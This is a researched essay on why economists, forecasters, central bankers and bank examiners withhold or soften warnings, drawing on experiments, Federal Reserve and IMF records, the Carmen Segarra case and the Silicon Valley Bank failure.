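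Orange cores were rarer than blue ones, so an orange report can stand for an alarm. Reporters who saw orange could announce blue, but those who saw blue had to report it. Reporters planned to be truthful 37% of the time when 20% of cores were orange, and 49% of the time when 40% were. The direction of this change fits the theory, in which honesty is possible only if at least 25% of cores are orange. But even at 40%, where telling the truth would have earned reporters slightly more, about half of their plans were dishonest.

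When 20% of the cores were orange, the evaluators put the chance that a reporter was well informed at 17% after a false alarm and 30% after a missed orange core. They put it at 59% after a correct alarm and 56% after a correct calm report. A false alarm therefore hurt a reporter's reputation more than a miss did, and a correct alarm earned almost no more credit than a correct calm report.

The experiment left out the strongest reason for honesty, since nobody would have died if a reporter hid an orange ball. Even so, about 30% of reporters mostly told the truth in both conditions, including the one in which they clearly gained by lying. Meloso and colleagues think an aversion to lying may explain this.

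### Telling the boss bad news

Psychologists have studied reluctance to pass on bad news since 1970, when Rosen and Tesser named it the "MUM effect", for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors.

This reluctance may have nothing to do with careers. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news, and the channel made no difference. These results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good. An analyst who softens a finding for a minister may likewise be trying to avoid upsetting the minister or feeling uncomfortable herself.

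Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, studied people who had to report their own mistakes, where the motive to avoid blame should be stronger. They asked 243 participants to set the bonus of a mechanic in an imagined factory who had admitted an error in time to limit the damage. Participants awarded $874 on average when the error cost the factory little and $674 when it cost a lot. This suggested that people would have the most to fear from admitting the mistakes that were most important to report.

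The researchers then tested the idea in a game played for real money, with 264 people in teams of one manager and two workers. If either worker made a mistake, the ambitious project was bound to fail, and a manager who knew could switch to a safe one. Workers hid 34% of their mistakes. Members of teams in which a mistake stayed hidden earned €2.17 each, compared with €3.88 when someone disclosed it. In a second experiment, workers hid 43%. But larger potential losses led neither to harsher punishment nor to less disclosure, so the effect found with the imagined factory did not appear when people had money at stake. The differences between conditions in *Crying Wolf* could also disappear with real money at stake.

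Managers in the first game punished a worker more for disclosing a mistake than for concealing one, which gave each worker a reason to let the other confess. The fines were too small to explain the workers' silence on their own, and Sloof and colleagues suspect that workers also disliked looking incompetent. An analyst worried about her career would want to avoid both punishment and looking incompetent, because a reputation for incompetence can keep her from being promoted.

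People also stay silent when they think reporting is futile. In *To hide or not to hide*, Baader, Bowen and colleagues (2024) varied whether workers could report a mistake anonymously and how likely the organisation was to respond. Removing both the fear of being fired and the sense of futility raised reporting by about 20 percentage points, and each change had a larger effect when combined with the other.

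*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) found an even smaller role for fear. In about 10,000 assessments of new ideas at a consumer goods company, middle managers sometimes passed fewer ideas upward when the hierarchy above them was steeper. In a laboratory study designed to find out why, people held back mainly when they felt they had little control over what happened to an idea, and fear of negative feedback seemed to matter little. Fear probably matters more for warnings, because a false alarm about a dam is much more embarrassing than a rejected product idea.

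The boss's behaviour can weaken both motives. In the research that NYU Stern describes, feeling powerless had much less effect on silence when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. *Can we talk* (2021), a three-week survey at a large healthcare organisation, also links good relationships with supervisors to less withholding of bad news. Surveys can't show which came first, since people who already speak freely may get on better with their bosses.

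## What forecasting and voting records show

Most participants in these experiments had little or nothing to lose. Stock analysts, economic forecasters and central bankers have careers at stake, and they make so many dated statements that researchers can check who was right, who disagreed with their peers and who kept their job.

### Stock analysts and economic forecasters

Analysts at brokerage houses forecast companies' earnings, and anyone can compare a forecast with the consensus (the average of other analysts' forecasts) and with the actual result. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the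 researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised their forecasts more often.

This is fairly good evidence for the cost test, because forecasters seem to be penalized for standing out and not only for being wrong. It isn't conclusive, since managers may see careless work that the accuracy figures miss, and carelessness could lead to both odd forecasts and dismissals. Staying near the consensus is also sensible for someone who knows little. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, and less likely if they followed many industries. An analyst who covers ten industries has good reason to rely on other people's forecasts even if her job is safe.

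Employers also cared about the direction of a forecast. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job. When an analyst covered companies whose shares her employer had underwritten, job moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. The reputational models don't predict this, because an employer who wants accurate analysts has no reason to prefer optimistic ones, whereas a brokerage that earns money from selling shares does. The closest parallel for Ines would be working at an agency that relied on dam owners for its budget, where even a correct warning could hurt her career.

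Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economic forecasters made more radical forecasts and became less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which covered 118 economists, and argued that age shouldn't matter if accuracy were the only goal. His finding is the opposite of what Lukyanov and Vlasova's main model predicts, which is that eminent experts will be cautious. It also suggests that job security doesn't guarantee better warnings, since established forecasters were bolder but less accurate.

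*Business Week* published its forecasters' names, whereas the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey that identifies participants only by code. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia survey and found results that contradicted his. The paper suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods may explain why the results differ. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because a radical forecast can't attract attention to a forecaster if nobody knows who made it. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the two surveys also drew on different groups of people, and a forecaster who sells predictions to clients may send the same ones to an anonymous survey.

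### Why forecasters rarely predict recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth from 1992 to 2014. Any year in which output shrank counts as a recession, which gives 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. A forecast counts as predicting a recession if it was for negative growth. The private forecasts are averages across forecasters, and the official ones come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

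| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, private | False alarms, private | Recessions predicted, IMF | False alarms, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

Forecasters missed 148 of 153 recessions, but their record could have been much the same even if none of them had been afraid to warn. Suppose growth will be −2% in a recession and 3% otherwise. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of recession, more than three times the usual rate, should expect average growth of 1%. Her forecast becomes negative only when she thinks a recession is more than 60% likely. Averaging across forecasters hides still more warnings, because if five out of thirty predict a recession, the average will usually stay positive.

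An and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the misses. Forecasters may lack the information or the models to see recessions coming. They may have too little incentive to predict one, because a false alarm could hurt their reputations more than a correct call would help. Or they may be slow to accept news of any kind. Forecasters did change their minds gradually. On average, when they revised a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they revised it by about another third of a point in the same direction by the following October. An and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern in recession years, when revisions were larger.

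An and colleagues also looked at booms, which forecasters missed in a similar way. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. They think this favours lack of information over lack of incentives as the explanation. It does count against a special fear of announcing bad news. But Ottaviani and Sørensen's models predict that experts will shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, which would make them understate booms as well as recessions.

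The IMF's forecasts were nearly identical to the private ones, even though its economists work for a different employer. If career concerns caused the misses, they must have had about the same effect in banks and in an international organisation. That is possible, especially if each group was watching the other, but shared data and models are a simpler explanation.

### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

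The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, sets US interest rates. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected the same for future meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

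Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared meetings in the four years before the discovery with those in the four years after. Because the economy also changed and gave members different things to discuss, they checked whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Newer members should have stronger career concerns because outsiders know less about their ability. If a newcomer started citing six more numbers per meeting and a veteran two more, the researchers would attribute the difference of four to career concerns and the other two to changes that affected everyone.

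The researchers used software that sorts words into topics and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the economy, mostly from prepared remarks, and then discuss policy. Greenspan usually opened the policy discussion with a proposal. The table shows how a newcomer's behaviour changed after 1993 relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the earlier average.

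| Part of the meeting | Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers cited | +48% |
| Economy | Time spent on data topics | +24% |
| Economy | Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% |
| Policy | Numbers cited | +78% |
| Policy | Statements made | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy | Concentration on a few topics | +9% |
| Policy | Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% |

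Newcomers seem to have prepared more for the discussion of the economy and then conformed more in the discussion of policy, as Prat's theory of visible decisions would suggest. The fall in questions is probably the most worrying result for early warnings, because people often ask about an odd reading before they are ready to defend a conclusion.

Some of these results are stronger than others. The drop in dissent is small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant effect when they used another researcher's hand-coded record of dissent. To check their method, they pretended the discovery had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers when describing the economy appeared to rise by about 48% then too, although that estimate was too noisy to be statistically significant. The evidence of preparation is more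 convincing in the policy discussion, where the same check showed no increase. But citing more numbers may only show that members wanted to look prepared.

To weigh preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later. By this measure, newcomers' influence rose by 1% to 6% on the next meeting and by 2% to 12% on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt, though they don't claim that monetary policy improved. I put limited weight on the influence measure because a newcomer who learned to talk about whatever the chairman cared about could also score highly.

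### Did career concerns make the committee's decisions worse?

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how the committee would have behaved if its members hadn't cared about their reputations. It uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, each classified as favouring tighter or looser policy.

In their model, each member has imperfect information about the economy, a personal leaning towards higher or lower rates, and some desire to be seen as an expert. A member recommends the tighter policy when her evidence for it passes a threshold. Publishing the discussion makes her recommendation matter more for her reputation but doesn't change her leaning. The researchers can therefore infer how much members care about reputation from the shift in thresholds after 1993, then set that concern to zero and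 recalculate the recommendations.

They found that career concerns reduced mistakes when the economy needed looser policy and increased them when it needed tighter policy. Looser policy was right more often in their data, so career concerns made recommendations moderately more accurate overall. This was mainly because members hid their leanings to look competent and unbiased. For example, a regional president known for always wanting higher rates might recommend a cut on evidence that would not otherwise have persuaded her. Members also distorted their advice in other ways, including by conforming, but these effects were generally smaller. Publishing the discussions also improved overall accuracy.

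This is the strongest evidence so far that career concerns can help, but it depends on how the researchers identify mistakes. Their model infers which policy was right from economic conditions and the pattern of members' recommendations, not from what later happened to the economy. If the whole committee overlooks a danger, the model is unlikely to detect the mistake. The overall result also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. Someone mainly worried about an overheating economy would conclude that career concerns had done harm.

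The two research teams also reach different conclusions about who cares most about reputation. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor values it more than the typical regional president. Before 1993, governors' recommendations differed from the chairman's policy about 29% of the time. That rate fell by about 10 percentage points after the change, while the presidents' rate fell by much less. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left out every governor except Greenspan, which they take as a sign that presidents respond more to career concerns. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, since one team compares governors with presidents and the other compares newcomers with veterans, but they make it hard to say whose warnings are most at risk.

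The committee's record can also show whether members kept useful information out of their official positions. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, measured disagreement that appeared in the published minutes but not in the votes. Adding it to a model built on 123 public data series reduced errors in forecasting the range of possible growth by about 4%, while adding the committee's own stated view of the risks did not help. The discussion therefore contained information missing from the official outlook, which is the kind of omission the gap test is meant to detect. But high disagreement tended to come before growth that was better than the public data implied, so the missing information was not mainly warnings. The forecasts also improved mostly for ordinary growth, not for the worst 5% of outcomes. The 1993 change halved the disagreement in the minutes, but Ortiz and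 Rodrigo could not detect any change in the information it provided about growth.

### Why rare disasters may be different

An FOMC member who serves for ten years makes about 80 recommendations. Suppose a good member is right 75% of the time and a poor one 60%, and observers can eventually tell which recommendations were right. If they start out thinking she is equally likely to be good or poor, a record of 60 correct recommendations out of 80 makes them 98% sure she is good. So even if she cares only about her career, it is worth the effort to prepare well and resist her own biases.

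Suppose Ines thinks that a certain kind of dam failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a colleague thinks the chance is 0.2%. Even if Ines is right, there is a 55% chance that it never happens during her 30-year career. After 30 years without a failure, an employer who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would give hers only a 37% chance of being correct. She would have little career reason to do the extra work or to speak up.

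Members of a rate-setting committee have to make a recommendation at every meeting, so they can't really keep quiet. An analyst who never mentions a rare danger, however, usually leaves no record that could be marked wrong. Wanting to look like an expert discourages committee members from always leaning the same way on interest rates, but it encourages experts to be reassuring about rare disasters, as the reputational models predict.

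People who worry about rare events can also lose influence without anyone being afraid or punishing them. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *Policy by Committee*, found that FOMC members hold different, lasting beliefs about how the economy works, and that the committee gives more weight to members whose beliefs fit recent data better. This is a sensible way to forecast next year's growth, but the beliefs of a member who expects a crash once every fifty years will usually fit recent data worse than those of a member who expects none. Her colleagues may have stopped listening to her by the time a crash comes.

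## Warnings inside the IMF and the Federal Reserve

The IMF is supposed to notice dangers that a country's own officials have missed. Its economists visit member countries, usually every year, discuss the economy with the government and central bank, and write a report. From 2004 to 2007, the IMF's economists gave no clear warning of the financial crisis building in the United States and Europe. In 2011 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which doesn't answer to the Fund's management, published its explanation of why they hadn't.

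Several senior staff members told the evaluators that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Staff also noticed that nobody penalized assessments that matched the prevailing view, even when they proved wrong. In the simple model of an expert's incentives, the blame for a false alarm (*F*) was therefore large and the blame for a miss (*M*) was close to zero. An economist in that position would warn about a crisis only if she thought it very likely.

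The IMF's member governments are its shareholders, and the largest economies hold the most votes. Many staff members thought there were limits to how far they could criticize those governments because, as one put it, "you're owned by these governments". They expected management to side with the government in a disagreement. Governments had occasionally asked the IMF to replace someone on the team that visited them, and staff across the organization knew about these cases.

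IMF staff and management reported no overt pressure to change their conclusions about the United States. In some other large economies, officials pressed IMF teams to tone down criticism, and one economist called the closing meetings "really just negotiation sessions on language". Teams seemed more comfortable giving harsh assessments to smaller countries.

The difference between large and small countries looks like good evidence of self-censorship, since the economists had the same employer and similar training. But it could also reflect sincere deference. The evaluators found that IMF staff were sometimes in awe of the big central banks, which had better data and many highly qualified economists. An economist who thinks the Federal Reserve understands American banks better than she does has an honest reason to defer to it, which she wouldn't have with a small country's small central bank.

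### The department that surveyed itself

Each of the IMF's area departments covers one region. In October 2009, one of the departments whose regions were hit hardest by the crisis asked its staff what had gone wrong. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* gives the main results, some only as rough fractions.

| Staff view | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Work on vulnerabilities and crisis risks should be a priority | 98% |
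| The department was strong at assessing vulnerabilities | Just under half |
| Others listened to their ideas and opinions | Just under half |
| The department made itself heard when IMF departments reviewed policy papers | Under a third |
| Country teams learned enough from each other | One-fifth |
| Managers had failed to provide the intellectual leadership the work needed | Well over half |

Some of the written comments describe career concerns fairly directly. One respondent wrote that staff "do not have the incentives to be too critical, especially publicly". Another complained that the department had "no courage to take on countries, especially G7" (the seven large advanced economies).

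In their answers about incentives, however, survey respondents often meant a lack of reward rather than a fear of punishment. Almost half thought incentives were a serious obstacle to getting the department heard, for example because good comments on another department's paper earned little credit. About 85% said incentives discouraged work comparing several countries. An economist who gets no thanks for working on a colleague's draft will probably do less of it next time, even if she isn't afraid of anyone. Lack of reward is still a career concern, but protecting dissenters wouldn't fix it.

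The survey covered only one department and took place a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. By then, respondents knew which risks had mattered, so their answers are weak evidence of what people thought in 2006.

### How the evaluators ranked the causes

The evaluators put weak analysis "at the core" of the most evident failures, particularly for the largest advanced economies. They blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to stay within one set of assumptions. IMF economists generally believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that a major crisis was unlikely in a rich country. The models they admired most represented money and asset markets only crudely.

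Poor internal governance "also played a big role", according to the evaluators. It included a lack of incentives to raise contrary views, unclear responsibilities, and a review process that didn't follow up on concerns. The evaluators ranked political constraints last, saying they "may have also had some impact", but did not consider them a major factor apart from possible self-censorship. They say the causes overlap and the ranking is subjective.

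The IMF's staff did warn about their main worry, that the United States was borrowing too much from abroad and the dollar might fall in a disorderly way. This was unflattering to the IMF's largest shareholder, so fear of Washington can't be the whole reason the staff were silent about American banks. But the warning is only partial evidence against that explanation, because staff believed the largest shareholders wanted the IMF to spend more time on exchange rates.

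Information also often failed to pass between IMF departments. The *Global Financial Stability Report* described some of the dangers that led to the crisis, but the reports on the biggest financial centres never discussed them. In a separate survey, almost half of respondents in area departments said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Other departments usually commented on a country report late in its preparation, after its writers had settled on their views.

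### The staff's reply

In a January 2011 response printed with the report of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, IMF staff accepted that they had failed to draw attention to the growing risks. But they said that their reports on the United Kingdom and the United States had mentioned many of the vulnerabilities that later mattered, and that they had misjudged how much damage those vulnerabilities could do to the whole financial system.

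They also objected that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation". They wrote that staff had arguably considered contrary views and weighed them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence. Most financial experts outside the IMF also missed the crisis.

The two sides also disagreed about data. The staff said they lacked information about risks outside banks' balance sheets and about connections between institutions. That information might have shown them whether securitization, or bundling loans and selling them to investors, was spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators thought missing data was a problem but not a core one. They argued that staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and debt, and that sparse data hadn't stopped the IMF from warning of risks in emerging markets. The staff seem to have had enough data to be worried,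 but not enough to say exactly where the losses would fall.

The staff's account can't be taken entirely at face value, because an institution may find it easier to admit an honest misjudgement than that its managers frightened people. Still, it fits the rest of the evidence reasonably well. On the belief test, most IMF economists probably did not hold the alarming view, so they had little to suppress. Some teams meet the gap test, such as the one whose closing meetings were negotiations over language, but nobody has shown that IMF staff were generally more alarmed in private than in their published work. On the cost test, the evidence consists of staff members' statements about ruined careers and a few replaced team members, with no documented case of the IMF punishing someone for warning about the crisis.

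Career incentives may have done more damage earlier, by discouraging economists from checking whether the consensus was wrong. If so, the belief test would fail partly because of career concerns. The evaluators' survey evidence makes this plausible, but it can't show how many economists would have changed their minds if they had checked.

One of the evaluators' proposed remedies was for the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasizing risks in the most important countries. The staff replied that this could produce routine lists of dangers, more false alarms and less influence.

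### Two insiders who did warn

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, presented a paper to central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks that usually produced good returns but occasionally caused terrible losses. It also encouraged them to copy each other, much as in Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding. He warned that banks might stop lending to one another and that a full-blown crisis could follow. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the meeting that the paper's premise was largely misguided.

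Rajan's career did not suffer in any obvious way. He went back to his professorship at the University of Chicago after leaving the IMF, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central bank.

William White was the chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. At the 2003 Jackson Hole meeting, he and his colleague Claudio Borio argued that dangerous credit booms could develop even while inflation was low, and that central banks should be more willing to raise interest rates to counter them. In doing so, they criticized the policies of their employer's owners. White stayed in his job until he retired in 2008, and then chaired a committee at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that reviews countries' economic policies.

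These cases show that a senior economist could warn in public and keep his position, but they are much weaker evidence about junior economists. Rajan had a university post to return to, and White was near the end of his career, so both had less to lose than someone hoping for promotion within the IMF. Under the comparison test, this is the pattern we would expect if career concerns kept others quiet. But people remember Rajan and White because they were right. To know whether warning was safe, we would also need to track the careers of economists who predicted crises in 2003 or 2005 that never came.

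As the staff pointed out in their reply, the people whom the evaluators praised for their foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, like many of the economists who saw no danger. This weakens the excuse that a conventional education kept the IMF's economists from seeing the crisis coming. Rajan recalled in *Fault Lines* (2010) that he had expected to write about how finance had made the world safer, but changed his mind after looking at the evidence. His account suggests that some economists gave no warning because they never looked at the evidence, rather than because they looked and stayed silent.

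### What examiners at the New York Fed saw

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim and Christopher McCurdy, a New York Fed official, based their review on about two dozen interviews. Dudley promised to keep the results secret, which Beim told ProPublica made his team bolder. A commission investigating the crisis published the report in 2011, among hundreds of other documents.

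The belief test gives a different result at the Federal Reserve than at the IMF. One admission in the review was "we saw issues but did not respond". According to Beim, officials had given long presentations about the risks building up in the financial system, but none of those meetings ended with a decision to act.

Beim's review blamed the New York Fed's culture. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their bosses, and managers insisted on consensus and several layers of vetting. According to the review, compromise often led to "less forceful language and demands on the banks involved".

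Requiring consensus can weaken a finding even if nobody is afraid. Suppose five reviewers rate the strongest wording they would accept on a scale from 0 to 10, and they choose 9, 8, 8, 6 and 4. A majority would accept wording as strong as 8, but all five would agree to nothing stronger than 4. The reviewer who chose 4 may be timid, or she may think the evidence is weak. Either way, outside readers won't learn that most reviewers were much more worried.

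Beim's own report nearly went through the same process. A supervisor had told him that within three weeks of starting the job, he saw examiners being captured by the banks, meaning they came to serve the banks' interests. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark. He refused, and it stayed in a footnote.

The review is good evidence for the gap test and weaker evidence for the cost test. People said they were afraid, but the published accounts don't describe anyone who lost a promotion for raising the alarm before 2008. Beim also thought some of the deference came from examiners' natural wish to get on with people they saw every day, which would soften findings even among examiners with no career ambitions.

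### The dismissal of Carmen Segarra

After the Beim report, the New York Fed reorganized its supervision and hired more specialist examiners. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience helping banks comply with regulations. She joined in October 2011 and worked on the team that supervised Goldman Sachs. After examining the bank's policies, she concluded that it had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance.

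The New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra in May 2012. She sued it the following year, and a court document revealed that she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

In one recording, Segarra's manager, Johnathon Kim, praises her hard work but says that colleagues find her abrasive. He asks her to be less "conclusory" and notes that she often says "definitely", a word he thinks she should use only if there is a consensus. In effect, he was advising her to hedge. In another recording, from the week before her dismissal, the head of the Goldman team, Michael Silva, presses her to change her finding. "But can't we say they have a policy?" he asks. Segarra offers to go over her evidence with anyone and to let her superiors overrule her once she has submitted her conclusion, but this doesn't satisfy Silva.

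Silva had earlier objected to a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, and the New York Fed's general counsel had restrained him. He told Segarra that he had lost credibility by insisting the deal was fraudulent, and he feared the same would happen over the conflicts policy. He wanted to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. This is close to what Morris's model predicts. Silva may have weakened a finding so that senior officials would take him seriously, rather than to protect Goldman. He had also helped Beim with his review, so he would have known about the danger of diluting findings.

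The New York Fed (2014) said that it dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds". It pointed out that she had no previous experience as an examiner and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. It also said that her colleagues had taken her concerns seriously and passed them to more senior people.

The facts about Goldman's policy were also disputed. Silva said he was surprised that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest, given Segarra's "repeated and adamant assertions" that no written policy existed. But a Goldman executive had told examiners in December 2011 that there was "no one policy per se". Segarra and another examiner said that specialists from other banks' teams had agreed with her in April 2012. Two former or current examiners with relevant expertise told ProPublica that the code would not satisfy the Fed's guidance.

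On this evidence, Segarra's case meets the belief and gap tests. She held a critical view, and her superiors tried to replace it with a milder one. Her case also comes as close to meeting the cost test as anything in the IMF or New York Fed material, because Silva fired her soon after she refused to change a finding. When he fired her, he said that the bank had lost confidence in her ability not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's". That could describe an examiner who wouldn't accept correction or one who wouldn't conform, and the recordings offer some support for each reading.

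Segarra's case is also weaker evidence about early warnings than it may seem, because she reported that a bank lacked a policy, not that she foresaw a particular harm. It is best understood as evidence about how the New York Fed handled disagreement. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* reports that examiners at another large bank complained of obstruction and that some asked for transfers, so the tension wasn't confined to one outspoken employee.

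The courts never decided why the New York Fed fired Segarra. Her claim depended on whether she had made a protected disclosure. The statute forbids retaliation against employees of banking agencies who provide information about a possible violation of a "law or regulation", among other kinds of wrongdoing. In *Opinion and Order* (2014), Judge Ronnie Abrams ruled that the Fed's guidance on compliance was neither a law nor a regulation. She also held that refusing to change a finding doesn't count as providing information, although a request to change one could be evidence of the employer's motive. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, according to Justia's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015).

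A bank can take dangerous risks without breaking a rule. The ruling shows that an examiner who gives an early warning about such risks may have less legal protection than one who reports a minor violation.

### The 2016 survey of bank examiners

After *This American Life* broadcast some of the recordings, the Fed announced a review of whether its culture stifled dissent, Legal News (2014) reported. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016) gave the results of a survey at the ten regional Reserve Banks that supervised large financial institutions. Of the 1,029 people who received the survey, 737 replied.

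In the survey's headline result, 71.8% of respondents felt safe to speak up at their own Reserve Bank, above the 60% norm that the survey company had calculated across industries. Sharing opinions with their immediate manager was comfortable for 84.1%. But only 54.1% chose "comfortable" for sharing views with their Reserve Bank's management, and 43.1% did so for "System decision-makers", the officials with authority over the supervision of large banks across the Fed. Respondents who didn't choose "comfortable" picked their biggest obstacle from a list.

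| Answer | Reserve Bank management | System decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable sharing views | 54.1% | 43.1% |
| Fear of not being seen as a team player | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Fear of retaliation | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Nobody would act on my input | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| I must have complete confidence in my view | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Unsure how to communicate | 3.4% | 9.2% |

The inspector general treated fear of not looking like a team player and fear of retaliation as milder and stronger forms of the same worry about performance reviews. Together, these fears account for about 47% of the people who were uncomfortable with local management, but only 28% of those who were uncomfortable with System decision-makers, for whom the most common obstacle was futility, at 33%. Career concerns were a large part of the problem but not most of it, and they seem to matter most with the managers who control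 an examiner's career.

The inspector general named five causes of reticence: managers didn't ask for views often enough, examiners had weak relationships with System decision-makers, some feared retaliation in performance reviews, some thought that nobody would act, and some believed that they had to be completely sure before speaking. The last is particularly bad for early warnings. One former supervision official said that examiners needed to trust their judgement, because waiting for all the evidence delays getting an issue to someone who can act on it.

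Differences between teams suggest that local managers mattered a great deal. On the New York team with the lowest scores, half of respondents felt safe to speak, and about 17% thought that management highly valued their opinions, compared with 51% across the New York Fed. Only six people from that team answered the survey, so its percentages could easily have been different. The inspector general's staff also interviewed 18 current and former members of the team. More than a quarter said that they kept quiet, or had kept quiet, because they feared retaliation by team management, and four brought lawyers to their interviews.

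People who were afraid may also have been less likely to reply to the survey. About 55% of the lowest-scoring team replied, compared with 80% of a New York team known for its openness. About 51% of everyone who received the survey both replied and said they felt safe to speak. The true share who felt safe is probably higher than that, but it may be lower than 71.8%.

The survey measured how comfortable employees felt speaking up, not whether their warnings got through. The inspector general found that employees and decision-makers generally thought decision-makers received the information they needed. Interviewees described two examinations in which team leaders had made clear beforehand what an examiner needed to find, and in at least one of them a coordinator specified how serious the findings should be. Such direction could lead reports to overstate or understate problems. But the survey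 contains no example of a danger that the Fed missed because an examiner was afraid to mention it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

San Francisco was among the better Reserve Banks in the 2016 survey. Of its respondents, 76.4% felt safe to speak, and 70.8% said that management explained its decisions, 12.3 percentage points above the average. Employees credited the head of supervision, who held breakfasts with new staff and praised people who disagreed. Even so, more than 20% said the biggest obstacle to speaking up to System decision-makers was that it seemed futile, and some described a culture of deference to senior officers.

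Silicon Valley Bank, which the San Francisco Fed supervised, failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The failure doesn't show that San Francisco's survey answers were wrong. The survey covered teams that supervised large institutions, generally those with more than $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only about $45 billion in 2016, so its examiners were probably not in the sample. The bank also failed almost seven years after the survey.

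Vice Chair for Supervision Michael Barr led the Fed's first review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published seven weeks after the collapse. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. So examiners had told the bank about many of its weaknesses, but Barr wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency".

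The examiners, however, were slow even to issue a finding on interest rate risk. According to Barr's review, they identified shortcomings in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they had finished doing so.

Barr's review attributed part of the delay to a change in expectations. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing them. They had learned of these expectations from internal discussions and from watching others, not from a formal policy. The pressure led them to gather more evidence and sometimes to take no action. Pillar similarly describes intelligence analysts learning what their superiors want to hear, and examiners in the 2016 survey thought they needed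 complete confidence before they spoke.

The Fed's inspector general gave a different explanation for the failure in September 2023. The office concluded that supervisors hadn't adapted their approach as the bank became larger and more complicated, that the Fed had badly handled the bank's move into a group of larger institutions, and that examiners should have looked more closely at the losses on the bank's bonds. These are problems of organization and attention, and they could have occurred even if examiners weren't worried about their careers.

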